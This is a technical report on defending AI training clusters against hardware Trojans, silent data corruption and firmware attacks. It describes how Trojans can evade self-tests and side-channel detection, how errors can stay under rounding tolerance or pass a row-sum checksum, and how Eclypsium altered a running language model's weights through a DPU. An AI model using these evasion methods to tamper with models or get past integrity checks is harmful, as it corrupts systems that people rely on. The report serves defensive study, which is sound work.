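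| Trigger | One chip, 30 days | 10,000 chips, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | Found within seconds | Found almost at once |
| 48 bits | Over 99.9% | Found within minutes |
| 64 bits | 0.014% | 75% |
| 80 bits | One in 470 million | 0.002% |

A cluster owner can therefore activate much rarer triggers than someone with a single chip, if every chip has the Trojan. But the attacker can cancel this advantage by making the trigger 16 bits longer, which takes perhaps a hundred more transistors.

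A billion tests a second is a low estimate for some parts of an accelerator and a high one for others. A recent accelerator does around 500 trillion multiplications a second. If every multiplier contained the same Trojan, triggered by a 64-bit pattern spread over two successive multiplications, random matrices would activate it after about ten hours on average. Logic that handles errors, permissions or start-up runs far less often, and random data may never put it into the state a trigger requires.

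Activating the trigger also isn't enough if the payload leaves the chip's answers unchanged. Comparing results with those from another make of chip exposes a Trojan that corrupts a multiplication, but misses one that leaks weights through a faint radio signal.

Many chips also test themselves when they start. A small circuit feeds pseudo-random patterns through the logic, compresses the responses into a short signature, often of 32 bits, and compares the signature with a stored value. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, an attacker who knows the patterns can try different versions of a Trojan in simulation until one produces the correct signature. For 32 bits, this takes about two billion attempts on average, which is feasible. The paper proposes choosing the patterns only after manufacture, when the attacker can no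 longer adjust the Trojan. The chip maker has to design the self-test to allow this, but a buyer can ask whether it uses the same patterns on every chip.

### A trigger that stores charge

The calculation above assumes that a trigger responds to a pattern of bits. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a Trojan that instead responds to how often a wire switches. Each time the wire changes value, a tiny capacitor gains some charge, which then gradually leaks away. If the wire switches often enough within a short time, the capacitor fills up and the payload gives the running program administrator privileges. When the switching stops, the charge drains within microseconds and the Trojan resets.

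Logic tests treat every wire as either 0 or 1 and check that each combination of inputs gives the right output. The A2 chip passes such a test as long as the inputs don't keep switching the chosen wire between 0 and 1. Software that simulates chip designs has the same limitation. More detailed simulators calculate charge but are too slow to run a whole processor for thousands of clock cycles. Yang and colleagues therefore had to manufacture a chip to confirm that the attack worked.

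The researchers put the Trojan into the OR1200, a small open-source processor, using a 65 nm process. It worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs never activated it at any of these temperatures. Five programs are a small sample, but the researchers had to write special code to make the wire switch fast enough, so accidental activation seems unlikely. Even a test that activated the Trojan might miss it, because most programs run the same way with or without extra privileges. A tester could make detection more likely by attempting a forbidden operation at the end of each test.

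Yang and colleagues expect larger processors to offer an attacker more suitable wires, although duplicated circuits would make those wires harder to control. In an accelerator, the closest equivalent to the OR1200 is one of the small processors that manage the chip. The attacker also has to get a program onto the machine, which is harder on a cluster that runs only its owner's jobs than on rented machines that strangers share. But the owner's jobs usually include software packages written by other people.

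The chip's designers can make this attack harder. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) proposes surrounding security-critical wires with guard wires, so that a foundry can't attach anything to those wires without moving or cutting a guard wire. The estimated overhead is about 1%. A buyer can't add guard wires to a finished chip, or check that existing ones are intact without knowing the layout.

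### Provoking rare events

Tools such as MERO need a chip's netlist to activate its rarely used wires. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to cause rare events in processors whose design the buyer can't see. It relies on a public design with the same instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can execute. Even if their circuits differ, two processors with the same instruction set have many internal events in common, such as a failed memory access or a cache refill (fetching new data into the processor's fast local memory).

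COVERT first runs ordinary benchmark programs on the public design in simulation and records which signals seldom change. It traces each of these signals back through the design code to the instructions that affect it. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then describes the corresponding event in words and writes a short program to cause it. If the program fails to compile, runs forever or doesn't cause the event, the model receives the error and tries again. Stricter coding rules and this feedback raised the share of events triggered from 24% to 47% in the circuit that fetches instructions, and from 28% to 62% in the control circuit. Further guidance and examples of successful programs raised both shares further.

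The public design was the OpenRISC processor mor1kx Cappuccino. Hasan and colleagues ran the finished programs on two other processors: Marocchino, which has the same instruction set, and PicoRV32, which has a different one, so the programs had to be translated. They counted a signal as rare if it was active at most 5% of the time. The programs triggered 253 of 304 rare events in Marocchino (83%) and 86 of 101 in PicoRV32 (85%). In Marocchino, the share triggered ranged from 79% in the fetch and memory circuits to 100% in the instruction decoder. For triggers that require several events, it ranged from about 60% in the fetch circuit to nearly 100% in the decoder and arithmetic circuits.

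These rates are shares of events triggered, so they are weak evidence of how many Trojans COVERT would catch. Both "bought" processors were open-source designs run in simulation, where the researchers could watch the internal signals, but the buyer of a real chip sees only its outputs. A signal that is active 5% of the time is also far more common than a 64-bit trigger. When Hasan and colleagues analysed the public design, they left out signals that never changed during the benchmarks, and an attacker might well prefer those signals. They also give no figures for ordinary or random programs on the two target processors, so it is unclear how much better the generated programs are.

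COVERT would be difficult to use on a GPU, because no public design appears to use the instruction set of a current Nvidia GPU. Nvidia uses the open RISC-V instruction set for small control processors inside its GPUs, but these run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a buyer can't run test programs on them. COVERT is better suited to other chips in the cluster that have a well-documented instruction set and run the buyer's code.

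### Power, timing and emissions

Side-channel measurement can sometimes detect an inactive Trojan. Even an inactive circuit draws a little current, and connecting it to an existing wire slows signals on that wire slightly. But it is hard to know what the measurement would have been without the Trojan.

A tester can make a golden reference from the delivered chips. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed measuring a few chips from a batch and then taking them apart to confirm that they contain no Trojan. The measurements form a statistical fingerprint for checking the remaining chips. This could suit a cluster owner if someone has altered only some of the chips. If the Trojan is in the masks, every chip has it. Either the destructive inspection finds it and the fingerprint is unnecessary, or the inspection misses it and the remaining chips match a fingerprint that includes the Trojan.

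Clean chips also differ from each other, because no factory can make billions of transistors exactly alike. If the power use of clean 700-watt accelerators varies by 2%, or 14 watts, that variation is 14,000 times the power used by a one-milliwatt Trojan and would hide it. Repeating a measurement reduces the meter's random error but not the variation between chips. More elaborate methods look for a pattern in the signal that manufacturing variation wouldn't produce.

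Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, used timing instead of power. The A2 Trojan shows how precise such a measurement might have to be. In simulation, it delayed the wire it was attached to by 1.2 picoseconds, or 0.03% of a 4,000-picosecond clock cycle (Yang and colleagues mistakenly give 0.33%). The processor used about 17 to 24 milliwatts while running programs. The simulated trigger used at most half a microwatt, less than the 3-microwatt variation in Yang and colleagues' power readings.

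*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method that compares a chip with itself instead of with a golden chip. A probe held above the chip records its electromagnetic emissions while it processes many inputs, and software groups the recordings by similarity. If they form two distinct groups, the smaller one may come from an active Trojan. Tahghigh and Salmani tested the method on an encryption circuit in an FPGA with four different Trojans. In one test of 1,000 inputs, the Trojan activated about halfway through and stayed active, and the recordings from before and after activation formed two distinct groups.

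This works only if the Trojan acts quite often during the test. Tahghigh and Salmani expect a triggered Trojan to appear in perhaps 2% to 5% of recordings, but their final rule is to classify a chip as "not suspicious" if less than 20% of the evidence points to abnormal behaviour. A Trojan that rare would normally pass. An accelerator also has many legitimate modes of operation, such as matrix multiplication, memory transfers and power saving, and each could form its own group.

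### Dormant Trojans in power recordings

*PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) tried to detect Trojans that had not yet been triggered. The software converts a recording of a chip's power use into a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A small transformer model takes the spectrum as 79 short pieces and classifies the recording as clean or infected. This can reveal a dormant Trojan if part of it, such as a counter, keeps switching in time with the clock.

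The recordings came from a public dataset of AES-128 encryption circuits on a Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGA. Senevirathne and Rezaei used eight Trojans that leak the encryption key, with around 10,000 recordings for each state of each circuit. Each recording covered one encryption. They trained a separate model for each Trojan, with a second version for the active state, and tested the models on recordings not used in training. The table shows the share of recordings that the models classified correctly. Guessing would get about 50%.

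| How the Trojan leaks the key | Trojans | Dormant | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in switching power | 3 | 95.5–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Radio signals | 3 | 82.8–89.2% | 84.3–92.4% |
| Changes in leakage current | 2 | 77.3–88.4% | 83.6–92.1% |
| All eight, average | 8 | 89.6% | 92.3% |

The high scores for Trojans that alter switching power make sense, because these Trojans contain circuitry that runs continuously, even before the trigger. The A2 Trojan has no such circuitry, and nobody appears to have tested this method on it.

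A buyer could not expect similar results on a delivered chip. Each model learned from labelled recordings of the same Trojan it later had to find, but a buyer doesn't know which Trojan to expect. Senevirathne and Rezaei did not test whether a model trained on one Trojan could recognise another. All the recordings for each circuit came from a single FPGA at 25 °C, so the models never had to distinguish a Trojan from ordinary differences between chips. The models may also have learned incidental differences between the clean and infected versions, such as the placement of the encryption circuit on the FPGA.

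To imitate manufacturing variation, the researchers artificially distorted the test recordings. Average accuracy on dormant Trojans fell to 86.9% with 10% distortion and 80.4% with 20%. This suggests that the method tolerates some variation, but artificial noise is a poor substitute for measuring a second chip.

### How small a Trojan can these measurements find?

According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, side-channel analysis usually misses a Trojan if the whole chip is more than 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. This 2015 estimate comes from 2007 work by Agrawal and colleagues, but they reported that signal processing could find Trojans that small, while the later paper treats that size as a limit. Agrawal's team based its finding on power simulations of representative circuits, not on measurements of manufactured chips. Yang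 and colleagues also give 0.01% of the circuit as the smallest Trojan that side-channel analysis can detect.

There seems to be no newer general estimate. The 2026 studies report how well they detected particular Trojans, but not the smallest Trojan they could detect. The old figure is still useful as a rough guide.

In an accelerator with 80 billion transistors, a Trojan three orders of magnitude smaller than the chip would have 80 million transistors. One four orders of magnitude smaller would have 8 million, slightly more than Intel's Pentium II processor of 1997. A circuit that recognises a 64-bit trigger needs a few hundred transistors, so it would be around 20,000 times too small to detect. Even this comparison overstates what the method can detect. Agrawal and colleagues warned that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes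 to the chips' design, and an accelerator has hundreds of times as many transistors. A dormant Trojan's share of the power is also likely to be smaller than its share of the transistors, because most of it isn't switching.

Measuring one part of the chip at a time would lower the detection limit. Tahghigh and Salmani used a probe 1.25 millimetres wide, and a probe of that size could be placed in about 500 separate positions above an 800-square-millimetre die. If it picked up only the signals directly beneath it, each position would cover about 160 million transistors, and the detection limit would fall to between 16,000 and 160,000 transistors. In practice, the probe would also pick up signals from neighbouring circuits, and the owner would have to remove the accelerator's cooler without letting the chip overheat.

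A tester could also run the same calculation on each of an accelerator's many identical processing units in turn and compare their emissions. Because the units are all on one die, this comparison would remove some of the variation between chips. It might expose a Trojan in one unit, but not one that is in every unit or in control logic that exists only once.

### Tests on data-centre GPUs

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to find a hardware Trojan in a data-centre GPU by any of these methods. The closest work is *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which monitored two Nvidia GPUs, the data-centre Tesla V100 and the consumer GeForce RTX 4060. It read the GPUs' performance counters rather than measuring power or emissions from outside. These counters record quantities such as the number of instructions executed and the amount of data read from memory.

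ShadowScope compares these counts with a record of the same program from a trusted run. Programs on a GPU overlap and vary in timing, so ShadowScope adds short marker programs to show where each part of the calculation starts and ends. It then checks each part separately. Almusaddar and colleagues tested it against four attacks, including memory overflows and Rowhammer. Under controlled conditions, it detected up to 100% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate as low as 0%.

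All four attacks came from software, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could not tamper with the counters. A Trojan might be able to falsify them. The trusted run would also have to use a clean GPU, because otherwise the reference would include the Trojan's effects. ShadowScope could still reveal a Trojan that is inactive during the trusted run and later changes how a program executes. A Trojan that alters a few numbers without changing the count of instructions or memory accesses would probably escape detection.

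Almusaddar and colleagues also explain that external measurements are harder on a GPU because the signal mixes the activity of thousands of simultaneous calculations. Even in earlier studies of small devices, the useful part of a power or electromagnetic signal was sometimes less than a thousandth as strong as the noise.

To measure a detection rate, researchers need some chips with a known Trojan and some without. They can make both cheaply on an FPGA by loading two versions of a circuit, but only a GPU's manufacturer could produce an infected GPU. An outside laboratory could still measure how much clean GPUs differ from each other in power use and emissions, which would show how large a Trojan must be to stand out.

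## Silent errors in training clusters and the tests that catch them

Researchers have no infected GPUs to study, but they can learn from defective ones. Ageing and manufacturing flaws have left many GPUs returning wrong answers without reporting an error, and operators of large clusters constantly look for them. This silent data corruption is the closest thing to the effects of a hardware Trojan that anyone has studied in real training runs.

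### How often clusters miscalculate

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs and attributed six unplanned interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption. At that rate, a single GPU would cause one such interruption in about 400 years. Other failures are far more common. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), Meta's hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions to silent corruption.

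Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), estimated that silent corruption would affect training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that Google repeated about 0.25% of training steps because something looked suspicious, and that 6% of these repeats involved genuine hardware corruption, or about 15 corrupted steps in every 100,000.

These figures include only the errors that someone noticed. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) argues that reported incidents understate the damage for this reason. Error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory, but the developers of the Laguna language models found that the corruption they saw came mainly from arithmetic circuits and the registers between them, which these codes don't cover (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026)).

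### Fifteen faulty machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same models on them and on healthy servers. They used a compiler that fixes the order of every operation, so all the healthy servers gave exactly the same results. Any different result from a faulty server was therefore an error.

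They first trained a transformer with about four billion weights and compared the results of each layer's two main parts. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values from the forward pass of attention (the part that lets each word draw on earlier ones) were wrong. Three of the 15 servers produced no errors in this test. On the others, errors often came in bursts with long error-free periods between them, and some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

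In a model of about eight billion weights, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. Over 2,500 training steps, the weights on every faulty server drifted steadily away from those on a healthy one, but the loss stayed nearly identical, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the fault.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of exam-style questions. Most of the models were about as accurate as those from a healthy server. But on one faulty server, the loss jumped near the end of training on the CosmosQA set, and the finished model answered 0% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.8% for the healthy server's model. The same server produced another useless model on the RACE set and normal models on the other four. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used faulty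 hardware, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was.

Several of these servers could have passed a short test. One made no errors for the first 450 steps of pre-training. Two others produced the same answers as a healthy server after all six fine-tuning runs, though both had produced wrong gradients in the earlier experiment. Checking too often can also hide a fault. One server made errors at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but very few when they compared results within every layer, probably because the extra comparisons left the chips less busy.

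### Simulated faults

Faulty servers are scarce, and researchers can't choose what is wrong with them, so others simulate faults. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) used the H100's design code, which they could access through Nvidia, to simulate permanent defects in its circuits. They collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output and reproduced them in software during 7,664 training runs. Each run trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 16 GPUs, one of which had a simulated defect.

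Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 124 million weights, in three number formats.

| Format | Normal perplexity | Changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

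Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because the runs that did not crash ended close to normal, but FP8 also had the most crashes. This is a reasonable tradeoff for an owner worried about tampering, since a crash is at least visible.

The runs failed in four ways. In some, the loss jumped and recovered, in others it jumped and kept getting worse, and in a third group it got worse without a jump. In the last group, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted further over time from those of a clean run. A common safeguard checks for NaN ("not a number", the code a chip returns for an undefined result), but it can't detect this gradual drift. Even models with nearly normal perplexity scored lower on two language tests, so the drift was harmful.

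The damage depended heavily on where the error occurred. Errors in a weight's gradient did little damage, partly because averaging over the GPUs diluted them. Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients each layer passes back to the previous one, entered later calculations before any averaging.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent, which sets a number's scale, had a measurable effect. With faults about once every 100 steps, the final loss of a model with 1.3 billion weights rose from 3.26 to 3.34. They added a detector that repeats any training step with a sudden jump in the size of the weight updates. This brought the loss back to 3.26 and slowed training by about 1%.

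In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results of different parts of two small transformers. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that decide which earlier words the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest change by the end. Their defence calculates the queries and keys twice, monitors other parts of the forward pass for unusual changes in size, and rescales the gradients to make bit flips less harmful. It slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on the other.

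The monitoring part raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. In a separate test with 10 corrupted values at a time, it detected 35% of the errors in one model and 15% in the other. Xia and colleagues also tested the detector from Altenbernd and colleagues, which slowed training by 11% to 12% and removed less than half of the lasting damage when only 10 values were wrong.

Researchers disagree about which part of training is most fragile. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust, while Tyagi and colleagues found errors there among the most harmful. The two groups simulated very different faults, and Tung and colleagues help show which are realistic. They used three million hours of simulator time to simulate defects in individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU, running 63 small test programs.

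About half of the recorded wrong values were zeros. Only 1.01% were NaN or infinity, so a check for these would miss nearly all of the other wrong values, though it could still catch a defect that corrupts thousands of values if one of them is NaN. Where bits were flipped, fewer than 40% of the wrong values had just one flipped bit, and exponent bits were affected least. Experiments that flip a single exponent bit therefore probably make hardware errors look more obvious than they usually are.

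### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test checks a machine before it joins the cluster. Ma and colleagues describe one cloud provider's version. After the usual factory tests, the provider installs the server, puts its computing units and communication links under heavy load, and trains a small language model on it. The provider then compares the output with stored correct values, and tests the server again whenever a customer returns it.

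A Trojan that was active during the small training job would make the hardware fail this comparison, just as a defect would. But if the stored values came from the same model of chip, they would include the effects of any Trojan in its design, so the owner should calculate them on hardware with a different design.

*SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of ByteDance's clusters, reports that defects often develop as GPUs age and depend heavily on the data. GPUs that pass general stress tests often fail on particular training inputs, and ByteDance's engineers estimate that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Their diagnostic system instead reruns the exact training job and data that caused a failure, and it has dealt with 40 incidents.

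Before training, the owner has no failure to reproduce, so the best substitute is a short run of the real training program on a sample of the real data. This run should load the machines as heavily as the full run will. *GUARD* points out that standard tests often miss machines that give correct answers slowly, so speed is also worth recording.

Machines can also develop faults later. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a two-stage system that checks for silent corruption during training. It draws on 35 million GPU hours of experience. Lei and colleagues consider earlier methods, including offline tests, too slow or too inaccurate for large clusters.

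### Repeating a step elsewhere

Deterministic replay means repeating a training step with the same weights, data and order of operations, then comparing the results. The order matters because computers round as they add. In bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. If the order varies between runs, healthy machines will produce different results. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) reports that 44 kinds of calculation gave identical bits every time on one Nvidia T4 GPU, but warns against assuming this of other hardware.

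Google's system for Gemini 2.5 immediately repeats any suspicious step and compares checksums of intermediate results from each chip to find the faulty one. On earlier runs, this search could take many hours. What a repeat can reveal depends on where it runs:

| Repeat on | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same chip | One-off errors | Defects and Trojans that give the same wrong answer every time |
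| Another chip of the same model | Most defects, and Trojans in only some of the chips | Trojans in the common design |
| Another vendor's chip | Trojans in the common design | Changes small enough to pass for rounding |

All of this assumes that the Trojan is active during the step. Altenbernd and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both repeat calculations on the same hardware, which works as a defence only if the error does not recur. In their experiments, they switched off the simulated faults before repeating a step. A Trojan triggered by the data would make the same error again, so the two results would match.

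The Laguna developers caught defective GPUs and several software bugs by using hashes to compare copies of the model with each other. But Altenbernd and colleagues note that checksums of the weights miss an error that occurs before the gradients are averaged, because every copy then receives the same wrong average.

Ma and colleagues propose adding one extra copy of the model, which repeats a different copy's work at each step and compares the gradients. In a cluster with 1,000 copies, this would increase computation by about 0.1% and check each copy once every 1,000 steps. If the extra copy ran on another vendor's chips, it could also expose a Trojan in the design that the main cluster's chips share.

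Nobody appears to have published a comparison between vendors for this purpose. Comparing the chips one layer at a time, with the same inputs to each layer, would work better than comparing two complete training runs. Ma and colleagues did this with their pairs of servers. It keeps rounding differences from building up, whereas over a complete run even tiny ones are enough to make the weights diverge. A slower, higher-precision calculation on an ordinary processor would show which chip was further from the right answer.

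### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and checking a matrix product can take much less computation than calculating it again. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a method for doing this in the 1970s.

Let *A* and *B* be matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, and let *C* be the product that the accelerator returned. The ordinary method of calculating *AB* takes *n*³ multiplications. Freivalds' check picks a vector *r* of *n* random zeros and ones and tests whether

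*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3*n*² multiplications in total. For *n* = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, or about 1,365 times fewer.

If *C* is correct, the two sides agree. If it is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one entry *d* that isn't zero, say in row *i* and column *j*. Row *i* of *Dr* is then

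*d* *r*ⱼ + *s*,

where *s* is the contribution of all the other columns. This is *s* when *r*ⱼ is 0 and *s* + *d* when *r*ⱼ is 1. At most one of these can be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely values of *r*ⱼ exposes the error. Each round therefore misses a wrong product at most half the time. Twenty rounds with new vectors miss it at most once in about a million, and still need 68 times fewer multiplications than calculating the product again.

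In exact arithmetic, this holds for any error, including one that an attacker designed, as long as the owner chooses *r* after the accelerator has returned *C* and does the check on a separate, trustworthy processor. The checksum that Ma and colleagues tried used a vector of ones instead of a random vector. Errors from a random defect would rarely cancel out within a row, but an attacker could get past this checksum by adding some amount to one entry of *C* and subtracting it from another in the same row, which leaves the row's sum unchanged.

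Checking every product this way would still be too slow. An accelerator that does 500 trillion multiplications a second finishes the example above in about 0.14 milliseconds, but the three matrices take about 100 megabytes in bfloat16, and sending them to the host processor at 50 gigabytes a second takes two milliseconds. The owner could check a random sample of the products instead.

### What rounding can hide

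Accelerators round their results, so *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* usually differ slightly even when the chip works correctly. The check has to allow for some difference, and an error smaller than that tolerance will pass.

Ma and colleagues set the check's tolerance with a standard formula, multiplying the width of the matrix by the format's rounding unit. For a width of 4,096, this gives about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and 32 in bfloat16. The formula is valid only for results up to 0.01, and in bfloat16 the check raised false alarms on healthy servers. In 32-bit arithmetic, it regularly flagged only one of the faulty servers. The researchers suggest this was because the errors were too small, the check reduced the load on the chips, or the errors arose outside the matrix multiplications.

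*Sketching the Error, Not the Product* describes two further obstacles. The chip makers' multiplication software is closed, so an owner can't build a check into it, and storing the results in bfloat16 adds enough rounding error to hide the faults a checksum should catch. *Calibrating the Checksum* takes a more practical approach, setting the checksum's tolerance by measuring thousands of correct products.

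By a rough estimate, an error in a single number could reach about a third of a typical value without setting off the alarm. Storing a number in bfloat16 typically changes it by about 0.16%. The random vector selects about 2,048 of the 4,096 numbers in each row. If their rounding errors are independent, together they come to about √2048 ≈ 45 times one error, or 7% of a typical number. With 4,096 rows to check, the owner might set the alarm at five times this level to keep false alarms rare.

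A small shift is easier to find if it occurs in every product and in the same direction, because averaging over 10,000 products reduces the random rounding noise a hundredfold but leaves the shift unchanged. Averaging doesn't work for a Trojan that alters only a few products.

Before training, the owner can avoid rounding by filling the test matrices with whole numbers from −64 to 64, all of which bfloat16 represents exactly. The sum of 4,096 products can't exceed 4,096 × 64² = 2²⁴, and 32-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number up to that size. If the accelerators add and return results in full 32-bit precision, healthy chips from every vendor must give identical answers, and Freivalds' check needs no tolerance. This test uses the same matrix circuits as training but only a narrow range of values, so it won't activate a trigger that needs a very large number or a fraction.

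### Accidental and deliberate errors

Training's tolerance of accidental errors is weak evidence that it would tolerate deliberate ones. Tyagi and colleagues found that defects acting in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, and Altenbernd and colleagues found no effect from faults in one step out of 1,000. But those errors were not aimed at any goal, and later training could correct much of the damage. AiSpy had such a large effect with one poisoned image because the attack could be selective about what it amplified. Even limited control over which errors occur could make a chip's attack more effective than random faults.

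An attacker can also avoid the signs that reveal defects. Tung and colleagues found that wrong values tend to recur at regular intervals in memory, which could help engineers trace the faulty unit. An attacker could design a Trojan to scatter its errors and keep each one within the rounding tolerance.

Defects and Trojans differ most in when they cause errors. A defect causes them whenever the temperature, load and data trigger it, whether or not anyone is testing. If it corrupts one step in 1,000 at random, a test of 3,000 steps has a 95% chance of including an error. This calculation doesn't work for a Trojan that stays inactive throughout the test, because its error rate during the test is zero.

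The owner can make this harder to exploit by continuing to check during the run, at times nobody could have predicted when the chip was made. Suppose a Trojan in every accelerator corrupts 1% of the steps in a run of 100,000. Repeating one server's share of 299 randomly chosen steps on another vendor's hardware would take very little compute and give a 95% chance of including a corrupted step. If the Trojan acted in only ten steps, the owner would have to repeat the server's share of about 26% of all steps for the same chance. Repeating a corrupted step would reveal the Trojan only if its changes exceeded the rounding tolerance.

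## Firmware, server controllers and GPU memory

Researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in the commercial equipment around accelerators and in the memory of some GPUs, and attackers have exploited at least one of them. Owners can do more about these vulnerabilities than about a Trojan, because vendors name affected products, publish fixes and recommend settings.

### Changing a model's answers through a network processor

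In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium showed that an intruder could change a language model's answers by altering the model's weights while it ran. According to Scripps News, the altered model rated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as far more likely. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to hospital. The tampering took less than a minute, and the user would not have noticed it.

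Eclypsium used an Nvidia platform but believes the attack would work on other makers' hardware. The intruder generally needs a network connection to the server's DPU or its management controller, and certain security settings must be off. A DPU can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the host's memory without going through the host processor. Network cards and GPUs normally use DMA to move data quickly. The IOMMU, a part of the host processor, can restrict each device to the memory it needs, but only if the operator has switched it on.

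Nvidia replied that the research "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, agreed that the attack was fundamentally like any other DMA attack and saw no reason to doubt the results. Both sides therefore accept that the attack works on a badly configured machine. It is unclear how many clusters are badly configured, and Eclypsium says only that the protections depend on how operators set them up.

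Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* promotes its products as a defence against data poisoning, leaked weights and hardware attacks. Eclypsium (2025) also announced that it had joined Nvidia's Inception programme, which gives it access to Nvidia's GPU technology. The outside reviews are therefore useful, though they confirm only that the attack is credible, not that it is common.

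In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov, another Eclypsium researcher, describes bypassing secure boot on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU. Secure boot is meant to stop a device from starting software its maker hasn't signed. Lyakhov used the bypass to install malicious software that starts before the DPU's operating system, then launched a DMA attack on the host.

Scripps News reports no test on a training run. Tampering with the weights would be harder there because they change at every step and are mostly in the accelerators' memory. If an intruder altered them on one server, that server's copy of the model would no longer match the others, and comparing hashes, as the Laguna developers did, would reveal the difference.

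Changing the training text in a host's memory would be harder to notice because the copies would still match. An intruder who can change a host's code could also install something like AiSpy, so the host is probably a better target for planting a particular backdoor than the accelerator's arithmetic.

### Vulnerable management controllers

A management controller works even when its server is switched off. Administrators use it to change firmware settings, install updates and control the server as if they were sitting at its keyboard, so an intruder who takes over the controller can do the same. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server for training large models, has such a controller.

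Nvidia's security team examined controller firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. The team's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. One let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in. Others exposed usernames and passwords, and one password weakness had been public since 2013. The firmware also lacked several memory-error protections that are standard in modern software.

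From the controller, the team took control of the server's operating system without its password. They also wrote to the chip that stores the host's firmware settings and switched off secure boot. A secure host configuration is therefore not enough if the controller is vulnerable, because an intruder may be able to change that configuration through the controller.

AMI has fixed the vulnerabilities, but each owner still has to install the updates, and delay can be dangerous. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a vulnerability in AMI's MegaRAC controller firmware that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. Cyber Security News reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, apparently the first management-controller vulnerability on the list. CISA lists a vulnerability only when it has evidence of real attacks.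 In summer 2026, the researcher HD Moore disclosed more controller vulnerabilities, which Scripps News says would give an intruder a way into the systems that Eclypsium attacked.

NVIDIA advises owners to put controllers on a separate network, keep them off the internet, install updates quickly, and watch for unexpected logins or changes to firmware and settings. Before training, the owner can test the separation by trying to connect to the controllers and DPUs from an ordinary training job. If the job can connect to them, malicious code in any software package the job uses can too.

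The owner should also compare every controller's firmware version with the vendor's latest release. This finds missed updates, but an intruder who controls the firmware can make it report any version. A stronger test is to connect a separate reader to the controller's memory chip and compare the chip's contents with the vendor's file, leaving out the areas that store local settings. Technicians have to open the server to do this, so most owners would probably test only a sample of servers.

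### Bit flips that give control of a GPU

The Rowhammer attacks mentioned earlier exploit a physical weakness in the memory itself, whereas Eclypsium's attack used a normal route into memory. Repeatedly activating one row of memory cells drains charge from nearby rows, and a bit flips if its cell loses enough charge before the chip next refreshes it. The attacker only has to run a program on the GPU and needs no permission to access the data that changes.

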